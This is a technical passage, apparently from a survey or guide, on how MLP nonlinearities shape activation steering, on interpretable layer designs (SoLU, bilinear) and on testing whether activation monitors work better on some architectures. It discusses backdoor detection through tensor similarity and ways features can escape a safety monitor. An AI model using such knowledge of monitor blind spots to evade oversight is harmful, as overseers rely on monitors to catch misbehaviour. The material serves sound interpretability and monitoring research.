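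In the tests with one global setting, rescaling activations to their original length after plain addition made little difference, but fixed rotation, which also keeps the length, had much higher perplexity at high scores. The first token may be responsible. Its activation vector is long, so addition with a fixed α hardly turns it, while fixed rotation and spherical steering turn it as far as the other tokens' vectors. Repeating the tests without steering the first token would show whether it causes the difference.

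In a further test, turning the remaining direction q by 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) while keeping the length and the concept score fixed raised perplexity by about 22%. The increase was larger when q was turned along directions in which activations normally vary a lot. A steering vector that mixes the target behaviour with a topic or writing style could cause similar damage at any length.

Other evidence favours keeping the activation's length unchanged. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a spherical method for safety steering did better on harmful prompts than a matched additive update that changed the length. The studies used different methods and tasks, so neither choice is clearly better in general. Both choices are probably safe at small angles.

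### A gated neuron's response to steering

After normalization, a steering vector reaches the gate and the up-projection of each gated neuron. Suppose it adds αa to the gate g and αb to the up-projection u. Leaving SiLU aside for now, the neuron's output becomes

(g + αa)(u + αb) = gu + α(gb + ua) + α²ab

The last term grows with the square of the strength α, so doubling α doesn't double the effect, and reversing the sign of α may not reverse the effect. The table shows a neuron with g = u = 1 and a = b = 0.5. The last column gives a linear forecast for the SiLU version, based on its slope at α = 0.

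| α | Gate and up-projection | Output without SiLU | Output with SiLU | Linear forecast with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | −2.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.00 | 8.57 | 4.05 |

Without SiLU, steering at a strength of 4 multiplies the output by nine, but steering at −4 leaves it unchanged. The output falls to 0 at −2 and rises again at more negative strengths, because both readings are then negative and their product is positive. SiLU makes this rise smaller but doesn't remove it. With SiLU, the linear forecast is too low by 0.28 at a strength of 1 and by 4.52 at 4, and it has the wrong sign at −4.

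The effect of steering depends on the neuron's starting state as well as the strength. With g = u = −1, the output without SiLU also starts at 1, but adding the same vector at α = 1 lowers it to 0.25 instead of raising it to 2.25. The same steering vector can therefore raise a neuron's output on one prompt and lower it on another.

Normalization limits the squared growth. Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to the stream and has a relative strength of 0.2 at α = 1. The normalized readings are then smaller by a factor of √(1 + 0.04α²), so at α = 4 the neuron's output without SiLU is 5.5 instead of 9. This output grows faster than linearly at first, peaks at 7.25 near α = 12.5, then falls and levels off towards 6.25. An ungated neuron has no product term, but its activation function also makes the response nonlinear.

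### How the output responds to strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed how token probabilities respond to strength in a simplified model without normalization. Steering changes each token's logit in proportion to a number M, the average log-odds of that token in text with the target concept compared with text without it. If p is the token's probability and M̄ is the current average of M over all tokens, then

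change in p per unit of α = p(M − M̄)

A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average. But steering also raises the average, so most tokens eventually end up below it and become less likely. Suppose three tokens have M values of 0, 1 and 2 and start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The middle token rises to 32% at α = 2.25, then falls to 14% at α = 4, when the third reaches 84%. A moderate strength therefore gives varied text on the target concept, while a high one concentrates probability on a few words.

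The same analysis predicts that the concept's total probability rises in an S shape and that the average loss grows as α² near zero, so halving a small strength cuts the added loss to a quarter. The researchers tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and medicine. Most concept curves were roughly S-shaped, with exceptions when punctuation became the most likely token. The loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at high strengths, as the limit described earlier predicts.

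As steering strength increases, measured behaviour often rises and then falls instead of following an S-shaped curve. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of most personality traits rose at low strengths, peaked, and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The two patterns may be compatible, because the probability of trait-related words can keep rising after the text has become too garbled for a judge to recognize the trait.

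Excluding failed outputs can hide the decline in output quality. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports that the induced feeling grew steadily with steering strength, but only 72% to 77% of outputs could be parsed at the highest setting, so the effect reported there describes only those outputs. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a helpful plotting convention, joining points with a line only where the fluency score stays above a cutoff.

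Curved responses also make it hard to compare a vector's effects in different settings. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares steering a model as an agent with steering the same model in chat. The effects weren't proportional to steering strength, so their ratio depended on the strength used. Comparing the strengths needed to produce the same effect is more informative.

### When steering moves the wrong way

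A steering vector that shifts behaviour in the intended direction on average can still have the opposite effect on some prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering lowered the probability of the desired answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

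Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond reliably. One was how closely the difference between each positive and negative example matched the direction of the final steering vector. The other was how well the two groups separated along that vector:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged, which also shortens the steering vector. For the most steerable behaviours, individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and for the least steerable ones more than four times as long. If all the differences had equal length, these ratios would mean average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Scaling every steering vector to length 1 removes this warning sign, so it is worth recording the original length first.

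Braun tried seven formats for the training prompts, and none solved the problem. The resulting steering vectors had pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but all seven were about equally effective and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. The lengths of the individual activation differences varied little within each behaviour, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. Braun concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours.

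The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model. The gated neuron above suggests a possible mechanism, which the thesis didn't test. If two prompts put important neurons in opposite states, a stronger vector could push each further in its own direction. Curved methods may help in some cases. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the largest benefit where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface.

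### How much nonlinearity an MLP needs

If MLP layers were close to linear, testing a small steering strength would be enough to predict the effect of a larger one. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) used 10,000 tokens to fit the best linear map from each MLP's inputs to its outputs in six models, then replaced one MLP at a time with its map and measured the rise in perplexity. All six models use GELU without gates.

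| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Costliest layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, without its first layer | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

In the Pythia models up to 1 billion parameters, Balogh tested only five or six layers. In GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-2.8B, replacing the middle layers hurt performance little, but replacing the first and last ones hurt it a lot. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer hurt performance most.

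Replacing the nonlinear computation with a linear map raises the loss mainly on a minority of tokens. In one middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the median token's loss rose by 0.003, but for one token in 20 the increase was 0.45 or more. These tokens are hard to identify in advance. Lists of words that needed the nonlinear version in one text had almost no predictive value in another, and a classifier that read the activations did only slightly better than chance. The classifier could still send about 40% of tokens through the linear map with little increase in loss, because the replacement barely affects most tokens.

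Balogh argues that some layers' nonlinearity was harmful, because perplexity fell after four MLPs were replaced with linear layers and the model was fine-tuned. The control experiment doesn't support this, since fine-tuning the original model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the version with four linear layers. Only a learned mixture of linear and nonlinear paths lowered it more, by 17.3%.

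The way errors build up across layers matters more for steering. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, so replacing 12 of them might be expected to raise it by about 35% at most. Replacing 12 at once raised it by 246% before fine-tuning. A steering vector passes through every later layer, so small departures from linearity can add up in the same way. Steering can also push activations outside the range of the ordinary text on which Balogh fitted the maps, and gated layers may be less linear than these GELU layers.

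### When a linear forecast is good enough

With normalization alone, the response to steering is nearly linear at low strengths. Treating the angle as proportional to strength overstates the angle by about 1% at a relative strength of 0.2, 8% at 0.5, and 27% at 1. Activation functions can make the response nonlinear at lower strengths, as in the gated example, where the forecast is 25% too low at α = 1.

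Two runs, one at α and one at −α, show how far this has gone. Let Δ(α) be the change in a logit difference, such as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Then

linear part ≈ (Δ(α) − Δ(−α))/2

squared part ≈ (Δ(α) + Δ(−α))/2

For the gated neuron without SiLU, the changes at strengths of 1 and −1 are 1.25 and −0.75, so the linear part is 1 and the squared part is 0.25. Logit differences work better for this test than probabilities, which flatten near 0 and 1 for unrelated reasons.

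If the squared part is below about a tenth of the linear part, and doubling the strength roughly doubles the effect, a linear forecast should be adequate within the tested range. It is useful for comparing candidate vectors or estimating an average effect between two measured strengths, but unreliable for predicting the effect of higher strengths, the effect of a reversed vector, or the response to a single prompt.

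### Finding a working strength

1. **Choose a layer.** Compute the steering vector at several layers from the middle of the model upwards. At each one, measure the separation d′ and how well the individual differences agree with the vector. Test the best two or three, since these measurements predict success without guaranteeing it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering middle to late layers promoted words more closely related to the concept than steering early ones did.
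2. **Scale to the local norm.** Record the stream's length at that layer for prompt tokens and generated tokens separately, leaving out the first token. If the spread is below about 10%, one α based on the median length is enough. Otherwise, scale the vector for each token, or use the matched-addition formula to reach a chosen concept score.
3. **Sweep both signs.** Relative strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 turn a perpendicular stream by 3, 6, 11, 22 and 39 degrees. Run each with the vector, its negative and a random vector of the same length, and include an unsteered run.
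4. **Plot the response.** Show the target behaviour, perplexity on ordinary text, and accuracy on an unrelated task such as mathematics, all against strength. Count unreadable outputs as failures. Add the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, because the average won't show it.
5. **Look for plateaus.** If the response levels off, compare the next-token predictions for several unrelated prompts. If they have become alike, the vector has overwhelmed the prompt, and the usable range ends well below that strength.
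6. **Look for reversals.** If the behaviour peaks and then declines while perplexity is still low, the cause may be the neurons' response instead of a general breakdown, so add more test points around the peak. As with signed latents, similar effects from both signs point to damage.
7. **Set a limit on lost quality.** Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the highest strength before the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect within an agreed rise in loss. If two strengths work about equally well, the lower one is safer.
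8. **Confirm the choice on new prompts.** Include prompts that don't need steering. If they suffer, apply the vector only to prompts that resemble its training examples. Repeat the sweep whenever the model, layer or prompt format changes.

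## Designing a layer for interpretation: SoLU and bilinear layers

A developer training a new model can choose layers that are easier to interpret. Researchers have designed two kinds of MLP layer for this purpose. SoLU encourages each neuron to have a single meaning that a person can label. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without its activation function, so a person can work out from the weights what the layer responds to. The current open models described earlier use neither.

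### How SoLU favours single neurons

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from the sigmoid approximation to GELU given earlier, xσ(1.7x). The sigmoid depends on one neuron at a time. They replaced it with softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

The softmax values add up to 1, so a large pre-activation leaves less for the others. For (4, 1, 4, 1), each 4 gets a share of 0.48 and each 1 gets 0.02, giving an output of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). For (1, 1, 1, 1), each entry gets a share of 0.25, giving (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). For (4, 0, 0, 0), the 4 keeps 95% of its size.

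A feature that relies on one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a feature spread evenly across all of them would shrink by a factor of thousands. This creates pressure during training to put each feature on its own neuron instead of storing features in superposition.

### The blinded study of neurons

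Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. One model in each pair had an ordinary activation function and the other had SoLU followed by an extra LayerNorm. They drew 60 random neurons from each model and mixed them so evaluators couldn't tell which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages with its strong activations highlighted, and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

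In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of passing neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, or from 20 to 25 of the 60 neurons tested per model, which could easily be chance. The researchers didn't know whether the larger model's neurons represent ideas too complex to recognize in two minutes or SoLU works less well in deep models.

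SoLU also helped researchers find neurons in early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. Three neurons each responded to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), and none responded to the English word. In the one-layer model, the researchers could check a neuron's label against its output weights. For example, a neuron that fired on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, also raised the scores of tokens that look like random mixed-case strings. This is stronger evidence for a label than a quick look at the examples that most activate the neuron.

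### The LayerNorm that brings features back

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. With a LayerNorm added between SoLU and the down-projection, models performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training was less than 1% slower. In a 16-layer model, the extra LayerNorm without SoLU gave about half of the gain in interpretable neurons, so the study's results can't be attributed to SoLU alone.

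The same LayerNorm can restore features that SoLU has made small. The table shows three sets of pre-activations in a four-neuron layer, where the LayerNorm has a gain of 1 and no bias.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, −0.002, −0.002) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

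The first row has a feature on a single neuron, and the second has one spread over all four. After SoLU, the first vector is six times as long as the second, but LayerNorm gives them the same length and restores the spread feature exactly. In the last row, where both features are present, the spread one almost disappears. A spread feature can therefore affect the rest of the model mainly when no strong single-neuron feature is active.

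LayerNorm also cancels the denominator of the softmax, since that number is the same for every neuron:

LayerNorm(x ⊙ softmax(x)) = LayerNorm(x ⊙ eˣ)

If the layer instead applied xeˣ to each neuron separately, the down-projection would receive the same input. The competition between neurons is visible only in the activations before LayerNorm. Like GELU and SiLU, xeˣ dips below zero for negative inputs, with a minimum of −0.37 at x = −1.

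Elhage and colleagues tested whether trained models hide features in this way by comparing passages at many activation levels, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, far more passages didn't fit the label after LayerNorm than before, especially among weak activations. One of the researchers then sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when they describe body parts, and found the same pattern. The sorting was informal, covered one neuron and wasn't blinded. The recovery in performance supports the same explanation, although LayerNorm may also have helped simply by making training easier.

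A monitor with a fixed threshold on SoLU's output could easily miss the feature in the table's second row, where the largest value is 0.44. The monitor should read the activations after LayerNorm, which are the down-projection's input. The study's neuron labels may not apply to those activations, since the researchers labelled neurons before LayerNorm.

In a note added after publication, the researchers wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. The researchers had hoped this would predict whether it has one meaning in general, but later experiments made that seem less likely, at least in models optimized to have clean large activations, which SoLU encourages. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about what neurons represent at lower activations, which a monitor may need to catch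 behaviour early.

### Turning a gated layer into a quadratic

A bilinear layer keeps all three matrices of a SwiGLU layer and removes SiLU:

m = W_down(W_gate n′ ⊙ W_up n′)

Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the normalized input n′. A linear readout p of the layer's output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries:

p·m = Σᵢ cᵢ (w_gate,i · n′)(w_up,i · n′) = n′ᵀBn′, where c = W_downᵀp

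B is a square matrix with one row and one column per input entry. It can always be written as a symmetric matrix, because n₁n₂ and n₂n₁ are the same product. In the explanation of massive activations, a similar matrix only approximates SwiGLU, but in a bilinear layer the formula is exact.

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. They split the readout into separate terms:

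n′ᵀBn′ = λ₁(v₁·n′)² + λ₂(v₂·n′)² + …

An input along an eigenvector raises the readout if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. The readout contains no cross terms between different eigenvectors.

Suppose a neuron has gate weights (1, 0), up weights (0, 1) and an output weight of 1. It computes n₁n₂, and its matrix is

B = [0, ½; ½, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues are ½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2.

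| Input | Term for (1, 1)/√2 | Term for (1, −1)/√2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| (−2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The eigenvectors show that the neuron's output is positive when its two inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. If only one input is nonzero, the two eigenvector terms cancel and the output is zero. All this can be worked out from the weights, without any sample text.

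The last row shows a weakness of the quadratic form, which always gives the same output for n′ and −n′. Designers can avoid this by adding a constant 1 to the input as an extra entry, because its products with the other entries are linear terms, which change sign with the input.

Two other neurons could compute ¼(n₁ + n₂)² and −¼(n₁ − n₂)², and their sum would have the same matrix B. The analysis therefore doesn't depend on how training divides the computation between neurons, and it doesn't require interpreting each neuron. But every readout p has its own matrix, so someone still has to choose a readout worth analysing.

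### What the eigenvectors show in trained models

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) first applied this method to small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. Each class has its own output score, so these scores were the obvious readouts. For handwritten digits, the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues looked like strokes of the digit or a typical example of it. For clothing, they picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

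Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Models of the same size trained from different random starting points had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In models trained without added noise, overfitting was visible in the eigenvectors, which put weight on stray pixels near the edges of the image.

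The researchers then used a puzzle with a known answer. A classifier had learned to output "true" for images similar to a hidden picture of a 1, or to the same picture with light and dark reversed. They trained a bilinear version and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the hidden picture. This is good evidence that the method can recover a real rule, but the puzzle suits it unusually well, since a squared term responds equally to a picture and its negative.

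They also used the eigenvectors to attack a classifier. They computed a pattern from the weights, without running the model, and added it to images of digits. The classifier then mistook many of the digits for a 3. Scrambled versions of the pattern caused fewer errors. Someone checking a classifier could use the same calculation to look for inputs that would fool it.

A language model's output directions are unlabeled, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, they chose a latent that responds to phrases such as "not bad" and promotes positive words. Its matrix showed that negation and negative sentiment had to occur together to activate the latent. The matrix had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), so it worked much like the n₁n₂ example. Two eigenvectors predicted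 the latent's value with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where it was active.

They picked this example by hand, but also tested many latents at once. On tokens where a latent was active, a single eigenvector predicted its value with an average correlation of 0.67. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for 69% of latents. Correlations over all tokens were generally lower, which matters for a monitor because false alarms come from tokens where the behaviour is absent.

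The result also depends on how long the sparse autoencoder was trained. In a model with 335 million parameters, training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A poor correlation may therefore come from an undertrained autoencoder instead of a complicated layer, and the usual reconstruction score wouldn't show this.

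### The cost of removing the activation function

Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of gated layer in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. One kind, ReGLU, uses ReLU in its gate. The table shows the final loss for each kind.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

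SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, this advantage nearly disappeared because the bilinear layer ran faster, though a faster SwiGLU implementation could restore it.

An existing SwiGLU model can also become bilinear through fine-tuning. The general form of SiLU is

Swish_β(z) = zσ(βz)

At β = 1 this is SiLU, and at β = 0 it is z/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues reduced β from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept SiLU, which is about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking. They tried only one schedule and measured only the loss, so it is unclear whether a converted model would behave like the original in ways that matter for monitoring.

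### Reading several layers together

A stack of bilinear layers is a polynomial whose degree doubles with each layer, so three layers give products of up to eight input entries. Writing out every coefficient quickly becomes impossible. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this by processing the layers one at a time:

1. Starting at the input, they rewrite each layer's weights so that its outputs are independent directions of equal size, and move the remaining factor into the next layer.
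2. At each point between layers, they compute which directions matter most to the whole network, taking all the other layers into account.
3. They drop the directions that matter least. A formula limits how much this can change the network's weights as a whole, though it doesn't limit the change in loss.

They tested the method on a three-layer network that recognizes digits in photographs of house numbers. Removing about 70% of the dimensions between layers didn't lower its accuracy of about 85%, and removing 90% lowered it only slightly. The network looked much more complicated when they analysed each layer separately. By one measure, the connections between layers then needed 83 to 229 dimensions, compared with 2 to 13 when they analysed the network as a whole.

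In the first two layers, products with the constant entry made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Those layers were therefore almost linear, so it was easy to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like digits. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper model with more interactions between layers would be harder to trace.

The bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. That is a noticeable gap on a task this small, although the paper's abstract describes accuracy as equal.

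### Adding back a gentler activation function

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to close the performance gap with a new gate, signed quadratic shrink. With the settings they used, it is

f(g) = (g − 0.01 sgn(g)) / (1 + 0.5|g|)

where sgn(g) is 1 for zero and positive values and −1 for negative ones. A gate of 2 gives 0.995, a gate of −2 gives −0.995, and very large gates approach 2 or −2. The function keeps the sign of nearly every gate and, unlike SiLU, it also keeps their order, apart from a tiny jump at zero.

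On clothing images, the new gate reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a bilinear layer and 86.8% for SwiGLU. On simple stories, in four-layer language models only 128 dimensions wide, the loss was 1.902 for the new gate, 1.907 for the bilinear layer and 1.904 for SwiGLU. The language results are not very informative, because the bilinear layer's loss was already so close to SwiGLU's.

This gate turns a reading of 10 into 1.67, while a bilinear gate would leave it at 10, so the layer is no longer an exact quadratic. Eigenvectors computed from the weights therefore describe a simpler layer than the one the model runs. Abohwo and Mosen found that the most important eigenvectors in image classifiers had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of bilinear layers. This shows that the two designs learn similar weights, but it doesn't measure how well the eigenvectors predict the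 layer's output. Using them to check a monitor would require measuring that first.

### Approximating an ordinary MLP

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the trained network unchanged and calculate the polynomial that best matches it. They assume the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, so averages over the inputs have exact or easily computed values. They can then calculate the best polynomial from the network's weights and the distribution's mean and spread. The method also covers gated layers.

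For one ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z is a standard normal variable, the best quadratic is

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z²

This explains 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. But it is least accurate for extreme inputs. At z = 3, it gives 3.49 instead of 3, and at z = −6, it gives 4.38 instead of 0. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual inputs that a safety monitor has to handle.

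Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the output of a digit classifier with one hidden layer. They also identified directions the original network relied on. Removing the linear approximation's four most important directions from the images brought the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 input dimensions, brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits.

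The calculation takes much more computation as inputs get wider. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and a stream with 7,168 entries has about 25.7 million. Even for the digits, Belrose and Rigg couldn't solve the quadratic case exactly with realistic inputs, so they started from a simpler solution and improved it by gradient descent. They left transformers to future work. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, discussed earlier, tests linear replacements in language models and reports large errors on a minority of tokens, which is a reason for caution here too.

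### Transformers built only from products

To make a whole transformer a polynomial, a designer also has to replace the softmax in attention. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, describe a version that computes two sets of attention scores and multiplies them:

pattern = (XᵀQ₁ᵀK₁X) ⊙ (XᵀQ₂ᵀK₂X)

The columns of X are the token vectors, and Q₁, K₁, Q₂ and K₂ are learned matrices. A transformer that combines this attention with bilinear MLPs is called multilinear. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability that use this kind of mathematics, including the one on bilinear MLPs.

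Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the polynomial form to compare two networks from their weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, equals the similarity of the networks' outputs averaged over normally distributed inputs. It is 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor.

For example, one network might compute n₁n₂ and another n₁n₂ + n₃². If n₃ is 0 in all the test data, the two networks give identical outputs on that data, but their tensor similarity is only 0.5 because the calculation includes inputs where n₃ isn't 0. This makes the measure useful for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

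The researchers planted a backdoor in a one-layer classifier for house numbers by training it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. They then scored each method on how clearly it separated versions of the model saved before the attack from those saved after it, with higher scores for clearer separation.

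| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Direct comparison of weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without needing the trigger and located it in the right class. Comparing outputs worked better, but only on images that already contained the trigger. Tensor similarity requires a trusted earlier version of the model, and it doesn't identify the trigger. Further training on harmless data could also lower the similarity, so a low score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

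The largest language model in that paper has two attention layers and no MLPs. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained larger models, with about 500 million parameters, to test their performance. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made almost no difference to performance. Models with bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss and had about 10% more parameters.

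Riggs estimates that bilinear attention performs between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention. It performed much worse in models the size of GPT-2 Small, possibly because the training settings were tuned for softmax at that size. The larger models normalize queries and keys, so they aren't fully polynomial. The results show that such models can learn reasonably well, but Riggs didn't test whether anyone can interpret them.

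### Reading weights and monitoring activations

A bilinear layer's weights show which inputs could raise a readout, including inputs nobody has tested. Detecting when such an input occurs still requires a monitor that reads activations while the model runs.

The weights can help to check the monitor before it goes into use. Suppose it is a linear probe with weights w on the residual stream after a bilinear MLP. Leaving out the probe's bias, its score is

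w·x″ = w·x′ + n′ᵀBn′

Here B is the matrix for the readout w. The first term comes from what was already in the residual stream, and the second from the MLP. The eigenvectors of B show which input directions make the MLP raise or lower the score. If the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue matches a direction for bullet points or code, the probe may raise false alarms on that kind of text.

This check covers only one layer. Someone must also recognize the input directions, which in a language model usually requires training a sparse autoencoder on data. The eigenvectors are always perpendicular, but the model's features may not be, so one eigenvector can mix several features. None of the studies above tested a monitor for deception or harmful compliance.

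The quadratic form makes steering easier to analyse as well. Adding αs to the normalized input gives

(n′ + αs)ᵀB(n′ + αs) = n′ᵀBn′ + 2α sᵀBn′ + α² sᵀBs

The last term depends only on the weights and the steering vector, so a builder can compute it in advance. The middle term depends on the prompt, so the same vector can still have opposite effects on different prompts, as it can with SwiGLU.

### Choosing between the two designs

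| | SoLU with LayerNorm | Bilinear layer |
|---|---|---|
| What it makes easier to see | Neurons that seem to have one meaning when strongly active | The input directions that drive a chosen output |
| What it may hide | Features spread over many neurons, which are small before LayerNorm | Features that share an eigenvector, and interactions across many layers |
| What a person has to supply | Sample text and a label for each neuron | An output to analyse and names for the input directions |
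| Cost in performance | Close to none, but 30–50% of model size without LayerNorm | About 6% more data than SwiGLU in a small language model, and almost none at 500 million parameters |
| Largest model interpreted in these studies | About 50 billion parameters, with an unclear benefit | 335 million parameters, one layer at a time |

SoLU has better evidence at scale than bilinear layers, but its main result depends on a measure that its designers no longer trust. Bilinear layers can be analysed with exact algebra, without relying on anyone's judgement of a neuron, but the evidence that the resulting eigenvectors are meaningful comes mostly from images and small language models. Neither design has strong enough evidence to justify changing the architecture of a large general-purpose model for monitoring alone.

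A bilinear layer is a more reasonable choice for a small classifier that screens prompts or answers. The classifier's outputs already have names, such as "harmful" and "harmless", so the team can compute the matrix for the difference between two outputs and examine its leading eigenvectors before using the classifier. If the classifier reads activations from a larger model, the team still has to work out what the eigenvectors represent in that model.

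## Testing whether an architecture is easier to monitor

The studies of SoLU and bilinear layers measured how easily a person can explain what a layer does. Someone choosing an architecture for oversight also needs to know whether a monitor detects the same behaviour more reliably in one model than in another.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should be monitored for the same target, such as compliance with a harmful request, with the same rule for labelling it. They should also predict text about equally well. A weaker model makes cruder mistakes, which may be easier to detect, and a model from a failed training run can look easier to monitor than one from a successful run.

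One trained model per design isn't enough, because training is partly random. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine times each, changing only the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Including the originals, this gave ten runs per size. Most runs of the same size had similar accuracy, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers with sudden jumps in loss. Even runs with similar accuracy agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

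The test data should not be used to fit the probe or choose the layer. A nonlinear probe is a useful check on the linear one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case where a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

The comparison also has to account for what a monitor can already learn from the model's output. A probe that predicts whether the model's answer is wrong may be detecting only low confidence, which a monitor can compute from the output probabilities. If so, an architecture that improves the probe would add little to oversight.

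### Controlling for output confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, built a test around this problem. The paper defines observability as how well a linear probe on a frozen model's activations predicts the loss on each token, beyond what the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector explain. Confidence here means the probability of the model's top choice. The test has four steps:

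1. Run the model on Wikipedia text and record each token's loss, confidence and residual stream vector at one layer.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from confidence and vector length. Label a token 1 if its loss is higher than predicted and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a linear probe on the residual stream to predict these labels.
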